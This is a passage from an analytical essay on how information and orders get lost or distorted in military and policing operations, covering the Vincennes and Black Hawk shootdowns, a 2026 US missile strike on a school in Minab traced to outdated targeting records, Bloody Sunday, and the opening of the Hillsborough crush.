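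American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member tagged the track as an F-14 on one of the large screens. The ship's main computer system never attached the military code to the track. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, William Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

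Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the label made much difference. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He may have been right, but that would mean the crew was already relying on a default assumption for much of what evidence should have established.

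Some of the other evidence was weak. Rogers noted that the aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency. An innocent airliner could easily have stayed silent, so the silence was only weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Rogers was also suspicious because the aircraft was a few miles off the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide and Flight 655 was well inside it, but the screen showed the corridor as a single line.

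The most puzzling reports concerned altitude. The ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing continuously, to 13,500 feet at impact. Yet in the last half minute or so before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator reported over an internal voice circuit that it was descending. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and depended on his air warfare adviser, who had the correct altitude available at his own console but passed on the spoken reports without checking them. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt the people making them.

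Three other crew members supported the claim of a descent. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. People sharing a noisy voice circuit can easily produce false corroboration, because each hears the others' claims before looking at his own screen. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely, given how little time Rogers had and how many other signs pointed to an attack.

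Investigators never fully explained the mistaken report that the airliner was descending. Fogarty suggested that stress had led the operator to fit the data to the attack he expected, or that the operator had confused altitude with range, which was falling. Another explanation is a reused track number. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the system later adopted 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. According to Cox's *The Fog of War* (2018), the computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, Cox writes, the control room told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

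Fogarty's records give this account some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and saw data for an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. After the engagement, Vincennes reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although the airliner's recorded speed was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a track crossover because he found no sign that two aircraft had shared number 4131 at the same time. But someone could still have asked about the old number, 4474, after it had been reassigned to another aircraft.

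In her master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) statistically compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data. She found support for Rogers's claim that the crew had confused two aircraft, and gave stress less weight than Fogarty did. Her sources included interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The tapes can't settle the question, because analysts couldn't recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their consoles.

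The track number was only part of the problem. Cox also reports that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, contrary to standing orders, and that some other naval officers blamed Rogers's aggressive handling of his ship. Entering those waters helped leave the crew with only a few minutes to identify an aircraft.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies patrolled to protect Iraq's Kurds. The crew of an airborne warning and control aircraft (AWACS), flying over Turkey, used radar and radio to direct aircraft and warn them of threats. The General Accounting Office (GAO) investigated for Congress, and its report, *Operation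 Provide Comfort* (1997), reviewed the Air Force's inquiry.

Unlike the crew of Vincennes, the people in the AWACS had the crucial fact. They knew that the Black Hawks had entered the zone, but they did not tell the fighter pilots. The pilots could not learn it from the daily flight order, which listed the helicopters' flying times only as "as required". The fighters were also supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered it, so their pilots had reason to expect no friendly aircraft there.

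The pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had unknown radar contacts. Several crew members had access to electronic information showing friendly aircraft nearby, but none of them mentioned it. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and couldn't hear the exchange.

The pilots then queried the contacts electronically. The accident board's president, whose opinion GAO reprinted, found that the lead pilot received a momentary friendly reply on one military mode, then none on two more attempts. His wingman tried once and got no reply. The missing replies were weak evidence of an enemy, since mountains, overlapping signals or a wrongly loaded code could all have prevented a reply from a friendly helicopter. The friendly reply was harder to explain if the helicopters were Iraqi, so it should have prompted more checking than it did.

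GAO found that the president was mistaken in attributing another failed query to the helicopters' use of the wrong code for the zone. If the pilots described their settings accurately, some of their queries should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters used. A later Air Force analysis could not establish why the pilots received none.

Each pilot then made one pass by the helicopters, at a speed and distance that made the markings hard to see. The lead pilot identified them as Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two". The accident board concluded that the lead pilot could reasonably have understood this as a second identification. The wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

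The wingman's report was false corroboration, although he had looked for himself. He would have seen two helicopters whether they were Hinds or Black Hawks, so his sighting was almost no evidence of which they were (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A later investigating officer thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, so the lead pilot may not have relied on the report.

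One person aboard the AWACS, the airborne command element, had authority to stop the attack. About a week earlier, another officer in that role had called off F-15s that were preparing to engage an Iraqi aircraft, and commanders had then reminded the fighter units that his decisions were final. Standing orders required pilots to report unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, but the pilots did not do so on 14 April. The officer on duty heard the call about the visual identification, but was considering whether the Iraqis had set a trap and did not expect the pilots to fire so quickly. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry.

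Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, gave the best-known explanation of the wider failure in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributed it to "practical drift", in which each unit gradually replaced the written rules with habits that suited its own work. The helicopter crews flew to their own schedule, and the AWACS crews came to regard them as outside their responsibility. These habits caused little trouble while the units worked apart, but when they had to work together, each relied on the others to follow rules that the others had abandoned. Snook also thought that having several controllers on the AWACS weakened the safeguard they were meant to provide, because each could assume that a colleague was looking after the helicopters.

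Snook explains why capable people in several units failed on the same morning, but he explains less about the pilots' haste. GAO's finding that F-15 crews had discipline problems suggests that the pilots' conduct was more than an ordinary local habit. Both accounts can be right. Better discipline might have given the AWACS crew another minute to speak up, but the pilots would still have had a false picture because the helicopters were missing from it.

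### Whether everyone needs the same picture

After the shootdown, the military added the helicopters' flight times to the daily order and gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters. Both changes gave crews more information in common. People who study teams disagree about how much information team members should have in common.

Endsley and others who write about shared situation awareness hold that people whose tasks overlap need the same understanding of the overlap. If a fighter pilot and a controller disagree about whether a helicopter is friendly, they can't coordinate safely. Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon instead describe distributed situation awareness, in which knowledge is spread across a system of people and equipment. Each person holds a different part. The parts need to be compatible rather than identical, and the right part has to reach the person who needs it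 in time.

The main argument for the distributed view is that sending everything to everyone makes important information hard to find. Waring, Alison and colleagues (2018), in *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster*, studied a nine-hour British exercise in which about 1,000 emergency workers responded to a staged train crash. Senior commanders delayed their first meeting while they waited for news from a lower-level meeting that had overrun. Information moved better when agencies established what each could do and what each needed to know. That supports selective sharing, but it also shows that people need some common knowledge, because they can't choose the right information for a colleague without understanding that colleague's job. The study observed a single exercise, so it cannot show how much sharing information this way would improve the outcome of a real disaster.

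The interwoven awareness that Sonnenwald and Pierce recommended for army staffs fits this position. They thought it should span ranks as well as specialties, and perhaps should not be identical from one person to the next. The two schools are closer than their terms suggest, because Endsley also accepts that different jobs require different information. They differ more over where awareness is located. In Stanton and Salmon's view, the system over Iraq contained the knowledge that the helicopters were friendly, but it didn't reach the pilots, while Endsley's view is that the pilots lacked awareness, whatever the AWACS crew knew. Judging human control has to start with Endsley's question of what the individual was aware of, since the person who fires can't act on knowledge that exists only in another aircraft.

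An identical picture would not have protected Flight 655, however. The F-14 label spread through the control room of Vincennes and then by radio to the admiral commanding the task force, who agreed to an attack if the aircraft kept coming. He had no usable live data link to check it with. Sides received the same label, but its captain, David Carlson, saw a steady climb on his own radar and none of the electronic emissions he would expect from a fighter, so he judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture.

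## How stored information goes out of date

The crews at Hormuz and over northern Iraq were trying to understand events only seconds or minutes old, whereas planners who choose buildings to attack often rely on records made years earlier. A record that was correct when an analyst wrote it can become false when the place it describes changes.

Engineers who study communication networks measure this problem by the age of information, which is the time since the observation behind the newest record available to the decision-maker. If t is the present and u(t) is the time of that observation, the age is

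D(t) = t − u(t)

Suppose a drone photographs a bridge every hour, on the hour, and each picture takes 20 minutes to reach headquarters. The ten o'clock picture is already 20 minutes old when it arrives at 10:20, and it is 80 minutes old by the time the next one arrives at 11:20. A commander who knows only that headquarters gets a new picture every hour might well assume that the latest one is never more than an hour old.

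### Old observations on new screens

The formula does not include the time the screen last refreshed. A map can redraw itself every second and still mark a building as a barracks because of a photograph from 2019. Later handling of the record does not change its age either. If a clerk copies it into a new database in 2023, and a reviewer approves it in 2025 after looking at the same photograph, the record gains two recent dates, but in February 2026 its age is still about seven years. Anyone who treats the reviewer's approval as new evidence that the building is a barracks makes the mistake of false corroboration.

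Even for a single target, some information goes out of date faster than the rest. A concrete building stays where it is, but its use may change over a few years and the people inside it change by the hour. A planner can therefore have exact coordinates for a building but a ten-year-old record of what it is used for. A merged display makes this hard to notice, because the old classification appears beside feeds that are seconds old.

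The age of stored information also differs from one person to another. A recent photograph of a building gives newer information only to people who can access it, so one office's information about the building can be years older than that of another office in the same headquarters.

### The odds that an old record is wrong

To estimate how many old records are wrong, suppose that a fraction r of sites changes use each year, whatever their history, and that none changes back. The probability that a record D years old is wrong is then

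1 − (1 − r)^D

Take r to be 2 percent, which is an assumption for the sake of the example and not a measured rate. A seven-year-old record is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13 percent. In a list of 1,000 such records, about 130 would be wrong. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, as these figures for 1,000 records show:

| Age of the records | Wrong if 0.5% of sites change each year | Wrong if 2% change | Wrong if 5% change |
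|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 7 years | 34 | 132 | 302 |
| 10 years | 49 | 183 | 401 |
| 20 years | 95 | 332 | 642 |

Most of these errors would not kill civilians. For example, a barracks may have become a depot or stand empty. But if one in 50 of the 132 changed sites in the middle column were now full of civilians, the list would contain two or three such places on average. If the sites change independently, the chance that it contains at least one would be about 93 percent. An officer who approves the targets one at a time would see only a small risk of killing civilians in each, even though the risk across the whole list is high.

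### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Sources differ on how many people the school strike killed. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists of names and matched some of them with details on body bags and caskets.

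The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's two main reports, as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) in September. Other news outlets repeated CNN's most important report, published in July, but their agreement adds no evidence because they relied on CNN's three sources. Some of those sources may also have talked to Bloomberg.

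### A note in an unconnected system

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the naval base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL. Bloomberg found that the separation was apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, and in one from December 2025 dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard.

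In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The tool was not connected to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, and the analyst's note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. When US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, drew up coordinates for the strike, it used outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, CNN's sources said in March.

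The analyst's observation was accurate, and nobody is known to have distorted it, but it had no way to reach the people who needed it. Linking the two systems would have helped, but probably not enough by itself, because somebody would still have had to decide that the observation was right and change the site's classification. Later reviewers looked at the same building and did not do so.

Old photographs are not a full explanation either. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrance and the playground were already there. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the IRGC facility beside the school, was more than ten years old. If both reports are correct, the label was older than the imagery,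 and officials may have seen the naval facility they expected, or may not have looked closely or at all. Accounts differ on how easy the changes were to spot. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described clear evidence, whereas Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, called the changes subtle.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on data entered by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. GAO, the congressional watchdog, described MIDB in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs". Yet according to the Los Angeles Times, Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats it as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. An error in MIDB can therefore put a school on a target list and also leave it off the no-strike list.

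Keeping such a database current takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some of its records on Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update their records on several thousand targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

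The planners for Iran had far less time. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that staff had to assess and approve the target list within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the aim was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond.

The software for developing targets included alerts that old records needed checking. According to CNN's three sources, senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the three said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one source as telling CNN, "It was obviously old info." Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the CNN report,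 adds that a target with such a warning needed a senior officer's approval to go on the list. The designers evidently wanted someone with authority to consider the age of the record first.

A warning about age is easy to override because it is usually a false alarm. At the assumed rate of 2 percent a year, a seven-year-old record is still right 87 percent of the time, so an officer who approved such records without checking them would seldom see harm result. When most of a list carries the same warning, it also doesn't help him choose which sites to worry about. But the alert only called for someone to check the record again, and a current photograph of the school, with children in the yard, would have been far better evidence than the record's age.

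Analysts did not have time to recheck everything, so they began with mobile targets and the sites that most threatened US forces, such as missile batteries and aircraft. This order made some sense, because a mobile launcher moves within hours and can kill American troops if it survives. But it left fixed sites such as the Minab compound largely unchecked. A mistake about a building can be worse than one about a launcher, because a missile aimed at a former barracks hits whoever uses it now, while the spot a launcher has left may be empty.

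Attacks on fixed sites were also the easiest to postpone, since a building would still be there a week later. But commanders would have lost some surprise by waiting, because the people and equipment inside could leave.

Overriding the warning may also have misled later reviewers. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through the later reviews. No source reports which reviewers could still see the alert, but if they saw an approved target without it, this was uncertainty absorption, caused by a senior officer's approval instead of a radio operator's summary.

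### The check that people left to others

The Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir, was between the intelligence databases and the final reviews. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, into what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called a "common operating picture". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a commander can select a target and assign forces to attack it by clicking on the same screen.

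CENTCOM staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, now took several minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from.

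Palantir denies that Maven was supposed to do this. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that military users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contracts provide. Even if Palantir is right about its obligations, the staff may have skipped a check because they believed the software was doing it.

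The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. Neither report says that Claude proposed the school as a target.

The people most likely to look for a school were the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists. The Biden administration had expanded their teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten to one. ProPublica, as quoted by Straight Arrow News, found that the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

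No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Its reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site. It might have, since the team's work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and Reuters later found the school in Iranian business listings.

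Under doctrine, commanders can also use target vetting, an optional process in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a war. CENTCOM did review its targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether it used vetting.

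This resembles the failure aboard the AWACS over Iraq, where Scott Snook thought that each controller could assume a colleague was looking after the helicopters. At Minab, analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all had some part in reviewing targets. A lawyer can correctly judge whether a naval facility is a lawful target without asking whether the site is still a naval facility, if he assumes that the intelligence staff have checked. The intelligence staff could have trusted the software. How much each group relied on the others or on the software is unknown, because the reported evidence of misplaced reliance concerns only some CENTCOM personnel's reliance on Maven.

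Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, looking for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many errors they miss. Their value will depend on what they can compare, because software can detect an old date or a contradiction within a record but needs another source to detect that a barracks has become a school. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing records with public sites such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June.

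### Disagreement about the cause

Semafor's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people rather than AI. They said the compound was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that intelligence staff had missed changes in the images and public information about the school. On this view, AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because it can search far more material than a human team.

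The first part of this argument fits everything published since. No one has produced evidence that software mislabelled the school, and the classification was already wrong when Maven processed it. The claim that AI would have caught the error is weaker, because CENTCOM was using a system that included AI and the error got through. Maven may have lacked a function for that check, as Palantir's later additions suggest. Bloomberg's sources took part in the Pentagon's investigation and spoke months later, so they were better placed than Semafor's to judge how CENTCOM staff had used the software. Their charge of overreliance is about how people used Maven, so it is compatible with Semafor's conclusion that humans were at fault.

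The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran gave a different account of the intelligence. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report of 17 September in The Straits Times. The mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime.

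A report of a commander's location goes out of date within hours and can be wrong even when fresh, so an error in one would be different in kind from a classification left unchanged for a decade. The two accounts may both be true, because someone who thought the building belonged to the IRGC navy would have found a claim that an officer was inside more plausible. The mission also criticised the failure to update the targeting intelligence. But the officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg are not reported to have mentioned a commander, and if one was the reason for the strike, correcting the database might not have prevented it.

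The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. In March Hegseth said of the investigation's findings, "we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The investigating officer submitted a report in April, but in October Bloomberg learned that Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). There was no sign of its release by early December.

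Few people inside the military have seen the findings either. In July, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that CENTCOM had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, although his sources thought the material could help commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not done the detailed assessment that normally follows a strike of this importance, because nobody had ordered one. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that assessment, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

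## How orders lose their limits and miss their recipients in crowd control

Even a commander with accurate, current information needs other people to act on it. People who relay orders shorten and reinterpret them, much as they do reports, which is how Cressida Dick's order to arrest a man reached the firearms team as an order to stop him.

An order usually contains an action, a purpose and some limits. A police commander might tell a unit to clear a square so that ambulances can get in, without using gas or going beyond the church. If the person relaying the order leaves out the action, the officers will ask what they are supposed to do, but they have no reason to ask about missing limits, because an order to clear the square makes sense without them.

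If each relay passes on any given limit 90 percent of the time, the limit has a 73 percent chance of arriving after three relays. For an order with two limits, the chance that both arrive is about 53 percent, assuming each limit is dropped independently. In practice, someone in a hurry may drop both together. With the same 90 percent rate for each limit, this raises the chance that both arrive, but also the chance that neither does, from 7 percent to as much as 27 percent.

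The sender learns what happened only from reports back, which tend to describe the action. She asks whether the square is clear and hears that it is. Unless somebody mentions how far the unit went, she will probably assume it stopped at the church.

Some people need to know about an order they have no part in carrying out. When officers push a crowd out of a square, they push it towards other people, who may need to open a gate or move a vehicle. A sender who is thinking about the officers doing the pushing can easily forget these other people.

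### Why crowds make this worse

Crowds are noisy, and when one becomes dangerous, many officers try to use the same radio channel at once. Several organisations often share the work, each with its own chain of command. In Londonderry in 1972, soldiers from at least five regiments were on duty alongside the local police. Commanders in a control room may see only part of the crowd, or see most of it without realising how little officers on the ground can see.

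The crowd also moves while the order is being relayed. If an order to arrest the rioters at a street corner reaches officers ten minutes later, they may go after people who were never rioting. Limits on an order often distinguish rioters from everyone else, so losing a limit can matter more in a crowd than elsewhere.

### Bloody Sunday: an order for one company

On 30 January 1972, British soldiers shot dead 13 people after a civil rights march in Londonderry, Northern Ireland. Thousands had marched against internment without trial, defying a ban on marches. Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010), in *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, found that none of the people the soldiers killed or injured had posed a threat of death or serious injury.

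The Army planned to let the march go through the nationalist parts of the city and to block the streets leading to the centre with numbered barriers. Major General Robert Ford, who commanded land forces in Northern Ireland, expected rioting and sent the 1st Battalion of the Parachute Regiment (1 PARA) to make arrests. Brigadier Patrick MacLellan ran the operation from a barracks across the River Foyle, and the battalion could begin arrests only on his order. He wanted the rioters and the peaceful marchers to move apart before he gave it.

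Much of the radio traffic from Bloody Sunday survives because James Porter, a radio enthusiast, recorded it. Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010) compared his tapes with the Army's logs in *Report of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* to reconstruct what each headquarters knew.

Just after 15:55, the battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford, asked to send one company, usually about a hundred soldiers, through Barrier 14 in William Street. His signallers told brigade headquarters that he could pick up "quite a number of yobbos" around the junction with Little James Street. MacLellan held back. A helicopter observer had just described a crowd stretching from that area to well beyond the Rossville Flats, so the soldiers would have run into marchers as well as rioters.

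At about 16:00 Wilford changed his plan. He told Major Edward Loden to be ready to take a second company, Support Company, through Barrier 12 in vehicles, but he did not tell MacLellan. Two minutes later his signallers asked the regiment at the barriers to assure brigade headquarters that there were still rioters about, "as they don't appear to believe us".

By 16:04 MacLellan had two useful reports. The helicopter observer thought many people were going home. The regiment at the barriers reported that about 500 people were at a meeting some 300 metres down Rossville Street and that about 150 rioters were still at the junction. Neither report covered the stretch of street between the two groups.

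At 16:07 MacLellan's senior staff officer, Colonel Steele, gave 1 PARA the order over a secure radio link. One company was to go through Barrier 14 and arrest rioters, and the battalion was "Not to conduct running battle down Rossville St". Saville and colleagues thought MacLellan knew enough to order this limited operation, but that another report from the helicopter would have been vital if he had intended to send soldiers down Rossville Street. His limits therefore allowed for what he didn't know, and anyone who ignored them was acting on information he had never judged good enough for what they were doing.

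The order became shorter as it went down:

| Stage | Who was to go, and where | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wilford's request, just after 15:55 | One company, through Barrier 14 | Arrests around William Street and Little James Street |
| MacLellan's order, 16:07 | One company, through Barrier 14 | No running battle down Rossville Street |
| Battalion log, about 16:10 | C Company, through Barrier 14, with a second company also mentioned | "No running battles" |
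| Wilford to his companies | C Company and Support Company, through Barriers 14 and 12 | None |
| Loden to his platoons | Support Company, through Barrier 12 | None |

The battalion log is a later typed version of notes, and this entry seems to combine several messages, so it may not be exactly what Wilford heard. The second company it mentions was probably A Company, which moved a few minutes afterwards. Wilford could not remember his own order but thought it was something like "go, go, go". He did not tell Loden to stay out of Rossville Street, or how far to go. He later said there was no need, because his soldiers already knew not to advance more than about 200 or 250 yards.

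The order's purpose also got lost. Wilford described his plan as a pincer movement that would trap the rioters between two companies. The commander of C Company understood that he was to confront the rioters, make them run and catch as many as he could. The lieutenant in Support Company's leading vehicle thought it dangerous to box rioters in, because they might turn on his men.

### The people who did not know

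Support Company drove up to Barrier 12 and found it shut. The battalion's headquarters had radioed ahead to have Barrier 14 lifted, but Saville and colleagues found no sign that anyone had made the same request for Barrier 12. The regiment there did not know that the operation had started. Two minutes after MacLellan's order, the regiment asked brigade headquarters when the paratroopers would go in and was told to leave that for the moment.

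Witnesses' estimates of the delay at the barrier ranged from a few seconds to three minutes. It was long enough for rioters to see the vehicles and run. By the time Support Company got through, Loden saw very few people near the barrier, and C Company had lost its chance to make arrests there.

The vehicles continued into the Bogside, a nationalist district where marchers and rioters were now mixed. The lieutenant in front was looking out of an armoured vehicle through a respirator. He later accepted that many of the people he drove among might already have been standing there and never have rioted. One vehicle stopped about 230 yards from Barrier 12. This was within the distance Wilford said his soldiers understood, but well down the street MacLellan had told Wilford to keep out of.

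Brigade headquarters did not know this. At about 16:12 the helicopter observer reported army vehicles in Rossville Street, without saying whose they were or how far they had gone. Perhaps a minute later, the battalion's headquarters reported that Support Company had moved on foot past a church and was in William Street. That had been Wilford's earlier plan. The signaller had probably not heard about the change and assumed that the company was still following that plan.

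Brigade headquarters then asked whether C Company had arrested anyone, and ordered it to withdraw if it had not. Neither side mentioned the limits. The message was also addressed to the wrong company, since C Company was the one MacLellan had authorised. The battalion's signaller promised to find out and acknowledged the order, and brigade headquarters seems to have taken this to mean there had been no arrests. At 16:17 it told the Army's headquarters for Northern Ireland that the operation had been abortive, although the battalion's log records a number of arrests.

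At about 16:18, brigade headquarters received the first message reporting that army vehicles were beside the Rossville Flats. The shooting was probably almost over by then, because only about ten minutes passed between Support Company's arrival in the Bogside and the last of the shootings. Saville and colleagues doubted that an accurate report after the soldiers went in would have changed the outcome, but they thought MacLellan might well have called off the arrests altogether if Wilford had told him about the new plan beforehand.

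The soldiers ended up among the marchers because the order lost its limit, but that does not explain why they fired. Saville and colleagues traced the shooting mainly to a false belief that republican paramilitaries were attacking in force. A lieutenant set off the shooting by firing over people's heads, and some other soldiers probably mistook his shots for an attack. The soldiers already had rules on when they could open fire, in a document called the Yellow Card, and no relay had removed them. The inquiry concluded that in most cases the soldiers lost their self-control and forgot or ignored their instructions and training.

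### Disobedience or misunderstanding

Army officers have disputed what MacLellan ordered. MacLellan and Steele told the first inquiry, led by the judge Lord Widgery in 1972, that they had known three companies would take part. Decades later, Steele still maintained that the order allowed all three. Another staff officer said sending a single company through one barrier would have been military nonsense, because it could not have got behind the rioters.

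Saville and colleagues rejected this, and their evidence is strong. The order in the brigade log closely matches the request on Porter's tapes. Three times after the operation began, brigade headquarters asked about C Company or told it to withdraw, and never mentioned Support Company. MacLellan eventually accepted that the log was probably right. As for the military objection, headquarters had relied on Wilford to say what would work, and soldiers from Barrier 14 could have used side streets to get behind the rioters.

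Lawyers for some of the families argued that there had been no order. Frank Lagan, the senior police officer in the area, was in MacLellan's office and could overhear the ordinary radio channel. He heard no order before MacLellan told him that the paratroopers had gone in. The inquiry concluded that Lagan had missed the order because Steele had used the secure link from another room.

If there was an order for one company, Wilford either disobeyed it or failed to understand it, and Saville and colleagues could not decide which. He was impatient with the delay and thought he was losing his chance to make arrests. He may have decided to go ahead and get MacLellan's approval afterwards. Or, in the heat of the moment, he may not have realised that the order allowed only what he had asked for. The inquiry considered that failing to realise this would be no excuse, because the order was clear.

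The inquiry was more definite in thinking that Wilford had misunderstood the words "running battle". He took them as advice not to get drawn into a dangerous fight deep in the Bogside, but in the context of an arrest operation they meant that his soldiers should not chase people down the street.

Better communication would have helped with a misunderstanding, though perhaps less than expected. Wilford could have repeated the order back word for word and still misunderstood what it meant by a running battle. Steele would have discovered the mistake only by asking where the soldiers would stop. He said later that it would have been better to name a place, such as Eden Place, that the soldiers must not go past. Saville and colleagues rejected his suggestion that the wording was at fault. They may be right that Wilford should have understood the order, but a named street would have been harder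 to misread.

If Wilford knowingly disobeyed, clearer wording would not have changed what he did, though it might have changed what others did if they had heard it. Wilford never passed the limit to Loden. Loden's signallers may have heard it on the battalion's radio channel, but nothing suggests that they told him. Loden said he had to argue with the officer at Barrier 12, who was reluctant to open it. If that officer had known that MacLellan had authorised only Barrier 14, he would have had a reason to refuse, or at least to call headquarters. Sending limits to other people as well as the commander who must obey them therefore gives some protection, whether the commander misunderstands or disobeys.

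### Hillsborough: an open gate and no warning inside

On 15 April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 people who had come to watch Liverpool play Nottingham Forest. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) published its *New Hillsborough report* in December 2025, after a long investigation. Investigators found that police had amended 327 officers' statements, and again found no evidence for police claims that the supporters' behaviour had contributed to the disaster. Officers' accounts of who told whom what therefore need some caution, but investigators could check many of them against camera footage and recordings of radio and telephone calls.

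Liverpool's 10,100 supporters with standing tickets all had to enter through seven turnstiles at the Leppings Lane end, which would have taken almost two hours even without interruptions. By about 14:45, with kick-off due at 15:00, people in the crowd outside were struggling to breathe. Inside, fences divided the standing terrace into pens. The centre pens looked full, while those at the sides were largely empty.

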